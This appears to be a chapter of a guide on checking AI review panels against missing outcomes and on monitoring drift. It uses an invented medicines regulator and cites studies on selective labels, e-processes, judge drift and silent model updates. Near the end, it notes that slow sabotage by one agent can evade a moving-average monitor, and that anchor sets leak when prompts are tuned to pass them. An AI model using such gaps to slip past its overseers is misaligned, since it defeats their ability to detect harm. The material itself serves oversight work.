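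Probabilities are easier to check against many outcomes than against one. One dangerous drug can't show that 20% was wrong, but if the panel gave 50 drugs a 20% chance of being dangerous and 25 of them proved dangerous, its probabilities were too low. The regulator can run this check on drugs that got 20%, because most of them stay on sale, but it can't easily check those that got 80%, because it suspends most of them.

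### What suspensions hide

Suppose the regulator follows the panel's advice on all 400 signals in a year. It leaves 390 medicines on sale, and 8 of them later prove harmful. It suspends the other 10, and nobody can find out whether they would have harmed anyone. The panel's results then depend on what we assume about those 10:

| | If all 10 suspensions were wrong | If all 10 were right |
|---|---|---|
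| Correct overall | 382 of 400 (95.5%) | 392 of 400 (98%) |
| Correct on suspensions | 0% | 100% |
| Share of harmful medicines left on sale | 8 of 8 (100%) | 8 of 18 (44%) |

The overall figure is fairly precise, but only because suspensions are rare. The outcomes reveal nothing about whether the suspensions were right.

The last row isn't comparable with the 2% limit on missed suspensions in the regulator's claim. That limit covers medicines that assessors would have suspended on the evidence available at the time, and some of the 8 medicines may have looked safe to everyone then.

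Leaving out the 10 suspensions would give 382 correct out of 390, or 97.9%, which could be misleading. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) warn in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* that accuracy on observed outcomes alone may overstate performance where it matters most. For example, a bail system would look too accurate if many of the people it kept in jail would not have reoffended.

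### When treatment stops before the outcome is known

Doctors face the same problem with patients who remain in a coma after a cardiac arrest. If doctors see no chance of recovery, most families choose to withdraw life support. The patient dies, and nobody learns whether they would have woken up. Researchers who count these deaths as proof that recovery was impossible can build a model that repeats the doctors' pessimism.

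Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 cardiac arrest patients at one US centre. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 had a clearly poor outcome. The other 1,431 died after doctors limited or withdrew treatment, or from organ failure or another arrest. The share of patients who could have recovered was therefore between 26%, if none of these 1,431 could have, and 86%, if all of them could have.

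The researchers asked 38 international experts to estimate the missing outcomes. Groups of three or four reviewed each case by video and could ask questions. Each expert then separately rated the patient's chance of recovery with continued treatment, on a seven-step scale from "no chance" to "more likely than not". The experts reviewing each case agreed that the chance was below 1% for 518 patients (36%) and at least 1% for 227 (16%). They disagreed about whether it was below 1% for the other 686 (48%).

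Two checks support these estimates. When experts reviewed 34 cases again at least a year later, they typically gave the same rating. The researchers also included 30 patients who had recovered, without revealing the outcome, and no expert put any of these patients' chances at 25% or below. But nobody can check the low estimates for patients who died. The experts also knew those patients had died, which may have made them more pessimistic.

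### Models that agree until the outcome is missing

In *Perils of Label Indeterminacy*, Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer (2025) examined how much the method of handling missing outcomes matters. Of their 2,676 patients, 1,026 had known outcomes and 1,650 had outcomes hidden by withdrawal of treatment. They trained ten models of the same type to predict recovery, each with a different way of handling the hidden outcomes. Four models used only hospital data, and six used the expert estimates, which were available for 1,428 patients, with three estimates per patient.

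They measured performance on known cases with the AUC, which works like the discrimination metric for agents: it is the share of pairs, each with one patient who recovered and one who didn't, that a model ranks correctly. Here are five of the ten models:

| How the researchers handled hidden outcomes | AUC on known cases | Share of withdrawn patients given a 1% chance or less |
|---|---|---|
| Left those patients out | 0.925 | 30% |
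| Assumed none would have recovered | 0.925 | 52% |
| Copied the outcome of the most similar known patient | 0.924 | 23% |
| Used all three expert estimates | 0.927 | 7% |
| Used the most optimistic expert | 0.926 | 0.6% |

Doctors often use a 1% chance as a threshold for continuing treatment, so the figures in the last column could affect who lives. For 323 patients, about a fifth of those with hidden outcomes, at least one of the ten models predicted a chance of 1% or less while another predicted more than 10%. For one patient, the predictions ranged from below 5% to above 70%. The models also ranked patients differently, so moving every prediction up or down would not reconcile them. A hospital that tested the models only on patients whose outcomes were known would have had no good reason to prefer any of them.

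Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, propose scoring the two groups separately. Their 2,497 patients included 1,068 with known outcomes and 1,429 with uncertain ones. They scored predictions for the first group against what happened, and for the second against the average expert estimate. They then trained 42 versions of a neural network, varying how closely it followed the experts and how much weight it gave to known poor outcomes. Three of the versions show the pattern:

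| Version | AUC, known cases | Brier score, known cases (lower is better) | Average distance from experts, uncertain cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known outcomes only | 0.882 | 0.116 | 41 points |
| Moderate use of expert estimates | 0.883 | 0.230 | 12 points |
| Strong use of expert estimates | 0.884 | 0.407 | 5 points |

A model can lower everyone's predicted chance without changing how it ranks them, so the AUC hardly moves, but the Brier score changes.

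The third version's 5 points are less impressive than they look because the experts gave most uncertain patients a very low chance of recovery, so a model that predicted almost no chance for everyone would also come close to the experts' estimates. The third version did lower its predictions for patients in general, even those who had recovered. Among the known cases, 68% recovered, and predicting 68% for all of them would give a Brier score of about 0.22, far better than 0.407.

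Closer agreement with the experts generally meant worse probabilities for known cases, so Shen and colleagues don't name a best model. This trade-off may come partly from the inputs. The network received only nine early features, such as age and heart rhythm, so a patient who recovered could look the same as one whose treatment stopped. Both studies took their expert estimates from the same project, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

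The regulator could score its panel in the same two parts, using real outcomes for the 390 medicines left on sale and asking assessors how likely each of the 10 suspended medicines was to cause serious harm. If one assessor's probabilities add up to 6 harmful medicines and another's to 9, the regulator can report that an estimated 60% to 90% of suspensions were right. It should label this range as expert opinion, because both assessors could be wrong.

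### Four ways to narrow the gap

Some methods recover part of the missing information from real decisions. Each depends on an assumption:

| Method | Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | The panel would give the same advice if staff were using it | A panel that only watches can't ask the manufacturer for missing tests |
| Random assignment | Advice affects patients only through the staff's decision | Staff mention the advice to the manufacturer, which then warns doctors itself |
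| Variation between assessors | Each assessor gets a similar mix of files | Senior assessors get the hardest files |
| Bounds | Suspended medicines differ from similar ones by no more than a stated amount | Staff acted on a phone call that isn't in the file |

In **shadow running**, the panel assesses every file, but staff make the decisions without seeing its advice. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the limits of this approach from experience with a small-loans company. The company could see whether borrowers repaid when loan officers approved applicants the model would have refused, but it couldn't check the applicants whom the model would have approved and officers refused, because they never received a loan.

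Suppose the panel disagrees with staff on 8 of 400 signals. It would have suspended 5 medicines that staff left on sale, of which 2 proved harmful. On those 5, the panel made three errors and staff made two. The panel would also have left on sale 3 medicines that staff suspended, and we don't know how many of those 3 decisions were right. Overall, the panel made between two fewer and four more errors than staff. The signals on which they agreed don't affect this difference, even when the outcome is unknown.

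**Random assignment** can give a more definite answer. The regulator couldn't ethically toss a coin to decide whether a dangerous medicine stays on sale, but it could randomly choose which files staff assess with the panel's advice. Suppose it splits 400 signals in half:

| | Staff alone | Staff with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Medicines suspended | 5 | 6 |
| Medicines left on sale that proved harmful | 4 | 2 |

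Let H be the number of harmful medicines in each half, which random assignment makes equal on average. Staff alone missed 4, so they rightly suspended H − 4 and wrongly suspended 5 − (H − 4), or 9 − H. That makes 13 − H errors. The same calculation gives 10 − H for staff with the panel, so the panel's advice prevented three errors, whatever H is. With so few harmful medicines, though, the halves could easily differ by chance.

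*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) develops this method and applies it to 1,891 criminal cases in Dane County, Wisconsin. The researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge saw a risk score's recommendation about cash bail. They counted it as an error if the judge required cash bail from someone who would have attended court and committed no crime without it, or didn't require it from someone who then missed court or committed a crime. Seeing the recommendation made the judge agree with it about 6 percentage points more often, but didn't significantly change the error rate. The researchers also estimated limits on the error rate of the score alone, and found that it would have required unnecessary cash bail more often than the judge did. They used interim data and present the results as an illustration of the method.

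A result like this doesn't always mean the advice was poor. Liu, Raji and colleagues cite a trial in which randomly chosen caseworkers were given access to a tool for recommending job programmes and largely ignored it. Later decisions can also distort a randomised trial. *Young ERC Resuscitation Science Masterclass Journal Club article* (2026) discusses this problem in cardiac-arrest trials, where a death may reflect a decision to withdraw treatment as well as the illness.

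**Variation between assessors** helps because a lenient assessor leaves some medicines on sale that a strict one would suspend, so their outcomes can be observed. Suppose two assessors each get 1,000 files at random. The strict one suspends 100 medicines, and 10 of the other 900 prove harmful. The lenient one suspends 20, and 30 of the other 980 prove harmful. The lenient assessor's files therefore contain 30 to 50 harmful medicines, depending on how many of the 20 suspended ones were harmful. Ignoring chance, the strict assessor's files contain the same number. Since 10 of those stayed on sale, 20 to 40 of the strict assessor's 100 suspensions were right. That assessor's outcomes alone would have allowed any number from 0 to 100.

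Some analysts also assume that the strict assessor would suspend everything the lenient one does, plus 80 more. Under that assumption, called monotonicity, exactly 20 of the extra 80 were harmful. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, consider monotonicity particularly unlikely when the variation comes from different decision-makers. One reason, analysed in *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* (2026), is that judges can differ in how they interpret evidence as well as in how strict they are. If one assessor worries most about liver damage and the other about heart damage, each will suspend some medicines that the other would keep.

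*Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy* (Goetze, Rémi and colleagues, 2026) followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days and whose treatment continued for at least four weeks. A third had a good outcome after a year, but none of the patients with two or more standard warning signs within 14 days did. This supports using those signs, but the study excluded patients whose treatment stopped earlier, so some outcomes were still missing.

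*Hyperacute Cytokine Kinetics and Early Interleukin-10 Elevation as Predictors of Neurological Outcome* (2026) reports that doctors at a hospital in Seoul withdraw life support only for organ donation, and that no patient in the study had it withdrawn. Even there, the outcomes may be an imperfect guide because, as Elmer and colleagues point out, doctors who expect a poor outcome may treat a patient less intensively without formally withdrawing treatment.

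**Bounds** can rest on a weaker assumption than that the suspended medicines are just like the others. Rambachan and colleagues let the evaluator state how much the cases with unseen outcomes might differ from the rest. Suppose 30% of medicines with similar files proved harmful after staff left them on sale. If the suspended ones were between 0 and 40 percentage points more likely to be harmful, the expected number of correct decisions among the 10 suspensions is between 3 and 7. For at least half to be correct on average, the difference must be at least 20 points, and assessors can discuss whether that is plausible.

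The researchers did this with loan applications to an Australian bank. When they ignored hidden differences, a credit score looked more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They then calculated how large the hidden differences would have to be for that gap to disappear.

### Forecasts that resolve sooner

The regulator can also ask the panel for forecasts about related events that it can check within months. For the diabetes drug, the panel could give probabilities that:

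- more than 20 new reports of liver failure will arrive in the next three months;
- a laboratory study due in June will find that the drug damages liver cells;
- another country's regulator will restrict the drug within six months.

Three forecasts for each of 400 signals would give 1,200 a year, although forecasts about the same drug aren't independent. The regulator can calculate the panel's Brier score for each type of question and compare it with the score of a simple rule, such as predicting that next quarter's reports will match last quarter's. If events the panel gives an 80% chance happen only half the time, the regulator has good reason to doubt the panel's probabilities of long-term harm as well.

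Good short-term forecasts are weaker evidence that the long-term ones are right. A newspaper story can double the number of reports about a harmless drug, and another regulator's decision may depend on politics. A panel could learn to predict report numbers and regulators' decisions without getting better at recognising dangerous drugs. Damage that appears within weeks may also have different warning signs from damage that takes five years to appear.

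Suspensions can hide short-term outcomes too. Once patients stop taking a drug, new reports stop coming in, so the first forecast no longer tests the panel's view of the drug. The laboratory study will produce a result whether or not the drug is on sale, so forecasting that result is a better test for drugs the panel wants to suspend.

Rambachan and colleagues describe a similar use of substitute outcomes in lending. A bank can't see whether a rejected applicant would have repaid its loan, but it may see whether that person defaulted on another kind of credit. To use this evidence, the bank has to make an assumption about how closely the two kinds of default are related.

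The regulator can partly test whether skill at forecasting early events carries over to forecasting later harm. It could run each version of the panel on past files that postdate the models' training data, score the forecasts of early events, and check whether the versions with better scores also gave better probabilities of later harm. It could check the harm forecasts only for medicines that stayed on sale, so even a strong relationship might not hold for suspended ones.

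## Tracking reliability over time

Suppose the regulator accepts the panel, and six months later its recorded failure rate has risen from 2% to 6%. The panel may have got worse, but it may also be handling harder signals, or the judge model that grades its summaries may have become stricter. All of these are drift, meaning a change over time in the system, its inputs, its grader or the standard that people apply to it. Each calls for a different response. (The regulator, its panel and their figures remain invented.)

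### Five changes that look alike

| What changed | Example | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| The model or its tools | The supplier replaces the reviewers' model | Run the old and new versions on the same files, with empty memories and the same grader |
| The agents' memory or interaction | One reviewer stores a wrong dose and the others repeat it | Run the current panel on the same files with its memory and without it |
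| The case mix | More signals involve conflicting studies | Apply the old failure rate for each kind of signal to the new mix |
| The grader | A provider updates the judge model | Have the current judge regrade old outputs that people have already graded |
| The professional standard | Assessors start to accept weaker evidence of harm | Ask assessors to regrade old files without seeing the earlier grades |

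The grader is the best place to start, because comparisons between versions of the panel rely on it. If the supplier has withdrawn the old version, the regulator can use its stored outputs, as long as the same grader grades both sets.

A change in the case mix can explain much of a rise in the failure rate. If regulator A's signals came to resemble regulator B's, the rate would rise from 2.0% to 4.4% without any change in the panel. If the rate rose to 6%, the change in case mix would not explain the last 1.6 percentage points.

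A change of standard is harder to detect because assessors don't always give the same case the same grade twice. A few reversals in both directions are probably slips. If nearly all the reversals go from "strengthen the warnings" to "suspend", the standard has probably changed.

There is little official guidance on any of this. For the NIST report *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) reviewed 87 papers and held three workshops with people who build, use and test AI. Participants asked how to tell when a model has become outdated, how far a score should move before someone acts, and how often to check. They also complained that they lacked good reference answers for live cases. The report collects these problems but doesn't recommend solutions.

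### Changes that nobody announces

The regulator may not know that anything has changed. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) distinguishes changes to the model itself from changes to the system around it, such as prompts, safety filters and search tools. It also reports differences between the places where a provider offers the same model. All nine providers it examined gave their models dated or numbered versions, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering a request was the one in the published safety evaluation. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" through ten documented releases in 19 months.

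A cheap test can detect some of these changes. For *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next tokens. These probabilities vary slightly even when nobody has changed anything, so the researchers compared averages over 24 hours. They found 37 suspected changes, or 0.86 per service per year. At GPT-4.1's prices, monitoring one service this way would cost about 14 cents a year.

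Because the prompt never varies and there is no grader, a jump in these probabilities suggests a change in the model or the equipment that runs it, though no provider confirmed a specific change to the researchers. A jump doesn't show whether the panel's recommendations have changed. Only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through one large gateway returned the probabilities. Where the test is available, the regulator could use it to decide when to run a fuller one.

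A single changed answer is weak evidence that the system has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote a database function that passed every test one day and a version that failed one test the next, and suggests that a silent infrastructure change was the cause. But one attempt a day isn't enough to distinguish a silent change from ordinary variation between runs.

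### Why live failures are too slow

Suppose the panel's failure rate on suspensions rises from 2% to 6%. With 10 such decisions a year, the regulator should expect 0.2 failures a year before the change and 0.6 after it. Even at the higher rate, the chance of a year with no failures is 54%. Some failures will also take years to detect because the harm they cause takes years to become apparent.

An anchor set is a fixed set of human-graded cases that the evaluator reuses to detect change. With 200 anchors, a rise in the failure rate from 2% to 6% would increase the expected number of failures from 4 to 12 at the next run, which could be tomorrow. If the results varied like those of a fresh random sample, an alarm triggered by nine or more failures would detect this rise 85% of the time and give a false alarm 2% of the time.

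Comparing the results file by file can be more informative than comparing the totals. If the 12 failures include the original 4, eight files have got worse and none has got better. If each change were equally likely to go either way, all eight would go the same way only about once in 128 times. As with reworded files, the regulator should run each version several times before it counts a file as changed.

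These figures assume that all 200 anchors test the decision in question. A random sample would contain very few suspensions, so the regulator needs to fill much of the set with replayed suspensions and expert-written scenarios.

### Leakage, ageing and renewal

Anchors become less useful with repeated use. The supplier might train on files that pass through its service, or staff might adjust the panel's prompts until it passes. The panel could also retain the files from the previous month, so the regulator should test a copy and delete its memory afterwards. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) recommends using fresh items alongside fixed ones to guard against leakage. If the panel failed on 1% of the anchors but 5% of new files of the same kinds, the regulator should suspect leakage.

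Anchors also become outdated. Hospitals may stop sending scanned letters and start sending tables, or a new class of drugs may have side effects that no anchor covers. If the safety committee changes how much evidence it requires for a suspension, some of the human grades will be out of date. The regulator should keep the old grades alongside the new ones so it can compare the panel with its earlier results.

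One way to renew the set is to replace 50 of the 200 files each year and run the outgoing and incoming files in the same week on the same version. Suppose the panel fails on one outgoing file and four incoming ones. The baseline for the renewed set is seven failures instead of four, although the panel hasn't changed. Without running both groups of files, the regulator might have blamed the three extra failures on drift.

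### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

If the regulator runs an ordinary test at the 5% level once, it has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If it runs a separate test every month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^12, or 46%. With weekly tests, the chance is 93%. Tests that share data raise the figure more slowly, but a regulator that keeps checking will eventually get a false alarm.

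An e-process avoids this problem. It works like a running bet against the claim that nothing has changed, here that the failure rate is still at most 2%. The regulator starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and updates it after each case:

- **After a failure**, it multiplies the stake by 3, because a failure is three times as likely at 6% as at 2%.
- **After a success**, it multiplies the stake by about 0.96, because 94% divided by 98% is 0.959.

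If the failure rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 3 + 0.98 × 0.959, which is 1. The bet is fair, so the regulator can't expect to make money from it. If the rate has risen to 6%, the average multiplier is about 1.08, and the stake tends to grow.

| Failures in 30 cases | Stake at the end |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 8.8 |
| 4 | 27 |

The regulator raises an alarm when the stake reaches 20, so four failures in 30 cases are enough. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) explains that, by Ville's inequality, a fair bet has at most a one in 20 chance of ever multiplying its stake by 20. The regulator can therefore check the stake after every case and stop at any time, and the chance of a false alarm will still be at most 5%. The paper also explains why multiplying by the ratio of the two probabilities is a good choice. Doing so makes the stake grow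 fastest, on a logarithmic scale, if the alternative of 6% is correct.

This guarantee holds only if the chance of failure stays at or below 2% whatever happened on earlier cases. Ten signals that share one outdated document could break that condition. So could an anchor set that the regulator always runs in the same order, if the files the panel usually fails on come first. Drawing anchors at random with repeats allowed solves the second problem.

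The bet still needs many cases. At a 6% failure rate, the stake would take more than 110 cases on average to reach 20. That many live suspensions would take over 11 years to accumulate, but a 200-case anchor set would supply them in less than one run.

A long-running bet can also react slowly. After 200 cases with the expected four failures, the stake is down to about 0.02 and would have to grow 870-fold to reach the alarm level of 20. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a solution in which the monitor starts a new bet at every case and adds up all the stakes. An alarm at 20 then guarantees only that the average wait for a false alarm is at least 20 cases. To guarantee an average wait of at least 4,000 cases, or ten years of signals, the regulator would have to set the alarm at 4,000.

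Zhou and colleagues also let the monitor learn what to bet on. For example, if recent files are blurry, it might bet that the next one will be too. The monitor compares each new case with a sample from before the change, and in their experiments a sample of 30 was enough to control false alarms.

### Did the panel change, or the judge?

If a judge model does the grading, a growing stake could mean that the panel has got worse or that the judge has got stricter. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two with human-graded anchors, which here are old outputs rather than case files. After every few new outputs, the current judge regrades one anchor chosen at random. The anchors and their human grades never change, so a shift in the gap between the judge's scores and the human ones must come from the judge.

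Li runs one bet on the new outputs and another on the anchors. If only the bet on the new outputs raises an alarm, Li attributes the change to the system. If the bet on the anchors raises an alarm first, or within a set number of outputs after the other bet's alarm (the "guard window"), Li attributes the change to the judge.

The experiments used replies from AI assistants and summaries of online posts, both with human ratings. Each stream had 1,200 outputs, with a change after the first 300, and Li ran 60 streams for each condition. The judge regraded one of 200 anchors after every five outputs. Li changed the judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in three ways: replacing it with the slightly more lenient Gemini 3.5 Flash, telling it to grade strictly, and artificially lowering its scores.

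Li compared the anchor bet with two other methods. The usual rolling test repeats an ordinary test on the most recent results. Page–Hinkley is an older change detector, which Li first tuned on unchanged streams. In each cell, the first figure is for replies and the second for summaries. The delay is the median number of outputs between the change and the alarm.

| | Rolling test | Page–Hinkley | Anchor bet |
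|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on unchanged streams | 75%, 67% | 8%, 3% | 3%, 3% |
| More lenient judge detected | 73%, 83% | 8%, 40% | 97%, 83% |
| Stricter judge detected | 73%, 83% | 65%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Artificial change detected | 73%, 83% | 100%, 100% | 97%, 100% |
| Delay, more lenient judge | 130, 168 | 555, 550 | 498, 555 |
| Delay, stricter judge | 138, 72 | 530, 248 | 370, 205 |
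| Delay, artificial change | 40, 50 | 295, 165 | 120, 140 |

The rolling test looks fast, but only because it raises alarms so readily. In 16 of the 60 streams of replies and 10 of the 60 streams of summaries, its alarm came before the judge had changed. (Li also reports that the anchor bet detected the more lenient judge in all 60 streams of replies. The 97% in the table probably leaves out two early alarms.)

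Detecting a change is easier than identifying which part caused it. With the more lenient judge, Li's method never attributed the change to the product, but this was partly because the first bet detects only falling scores. The stricter judge was a harder test because it made the product look worse. With a guard window of 50 outputs, the method wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 streams of replies and 5 of 120 streams of summaries. With a window of 300, these errors fell to 10 and 0, but a wider window also means a longer wait before the method can attribute a change to the product.

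In half of those 120 streams, the product had also got worse, but Li still counts "judge" as the right verdict, reasoning that nobody can trust the first alarm until someone has checked the judge. A regulator that gets this verdict should therefore repair or replace the judge and then retest the panel, which may also have a problem.

Using fewer anchors saves money but can keep the method from distinguishing a change in the judge from a change in the product. With 50 anchors and one regrade every 20 outputs, the method detected the more lenient judge only 7% of the time on both datasets. With 150 anchors and one regrade every eight outputs, it detected that judge 62% of the time on one dataset and 38% on the other. After the artificial change, the method with 50 anchors also wrongly attributed 48 of 60 judge changes to the product on replies and 58 of 60 on summaries. The full version cost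 about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade every output, and regrading the anchors accounted for 20 percentage points of that. People also had to grade the 200 anchors once.

A delay of 370 outputs would last almost a year for the medicines panel, but only because Li ties each regrade to five new outputs. The 498 outputs in the table correspond to about 100 regrades, which a judge model could do in an afternoon. The regulator can therefore regrade its anchors in one batch every month, however few signals arrive. It should first have the judge grade each anchor several times, or ordinary variation in the judge's scores could distort the baseline.

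### Agents that learn from each other

A fixed baseline works less well when agents are supposed to change. *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt, 2026) simulated five agents that asked one another questions and remembered the answers. The right answers to 10 of the 50 questions changed over time. Agents that never replaced an old answer fell to about 20% accuracy on those questions, so some drift in the agents' behaviour was necessary to stay accurate.

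A control chart is a factory method that raises an alarm when a measurement moves too far from its past average, usually two or three standard deviations. The researchers applied one to a summary of how all the agents answered. When they used a fixed average from an early period, the chart repeatedly raised alarms about ordinary learning. Most of those alarms disappeared when they used the average of the latest 200 rounds instead.

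The moving average created a different weakness by adapting to slow changes. When the researchers switched one agent to a false answer over 10 rounds, the chart raised an alarm. When they spread the switch over 800 rounds, the average moved with it and the chart mostly raised no alarm, while the other agents became less accurate. Helm and colleagues conjecture that every monitor faces this choice between flagging real learning and missing slow sabotage. They have proved only that a monitor with a moving average can miss a slow enough change, and their simulated agents were much simpler than a medicines panel.

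The regulator can reduce the problem by using anchors with settled answers. A failed anchor shows that behaviour has got worse, while the chart shows only that it has changed. Suppose one reviewer gradually persuades the others that a pattern of liver damage is harmless. A monthly chart based on recent behaviour might never raise an alarm, but the panel would start to fail on anchors that contain this pattern. The regulator should always compare anchor results with those from the first month as well as the previous month. Errors that affect no anchor would still go undetected.

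### What survives an update

An update makes the regulator's claim lapse, but much of the evidence behind it survives. Suppose the supplier gives all three reviewers a new model and changes nothing else:

| Evidence | What to do with it |
|---|---|
| Case files, assessors' grades and response sets | Keep |
| Operational profile | Keep, and go on updating it |
| Tests of the aggregator on invented opinions | Keep, if the new reviewers write opinions in the same format |
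| Validation of the judge model | Check again on a sample of new outputs, because the new reviewers may make different errors |
| The old panel's record | Use only as a prior, and say so |
| Failure rates, consistency and calibration | Collect again |
| How often the reviewers fail together | Collect again |
| Estimates of very rare failures | Collect again |

Other changes leave more of the earlier evidence usable. If only the judge has changed, the regulator can validate the new judge and then have it regrade the stored outputs. If the standard has changed, assessors can regrade the same outputs under the new one. If the case mix has changed, the failure rate for each kind of signal still holds, so the regulator needs only to reweight the rates and test more files of the kinds that have become common. These corrections are possible only if the regulator has kept every file, output and grade.

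Abraham and Bucknall propose matching the response to the size of the change. A provider would log any change to a component, update its documentation if behaviour drifted past a threshold, and run a full evaluation if capabilities or refusals changed substantially. Their thresholds are only illustrative. This is a sensible way to limit the work, but the regulator should run its anchors after even a small change to a prompt, since a few words can affect every file. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, adds that an alarm may be a reason to suspend old guarantees and rebuild them, even if nobody has announced an update.

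The regulator also can't wait for live evidence, because the model will be updated too often. At the average rate that Chauvin and colleagues found, it would change about once every 14 months, and the 15-year count of live cases needed to test the 2% limit would restart each time. With a stored set of 149 realistic suspension files, the regulator could repeat the whole test within days of an update. Until the new version has passed, staff should decide on suspensions without relying on the panel.
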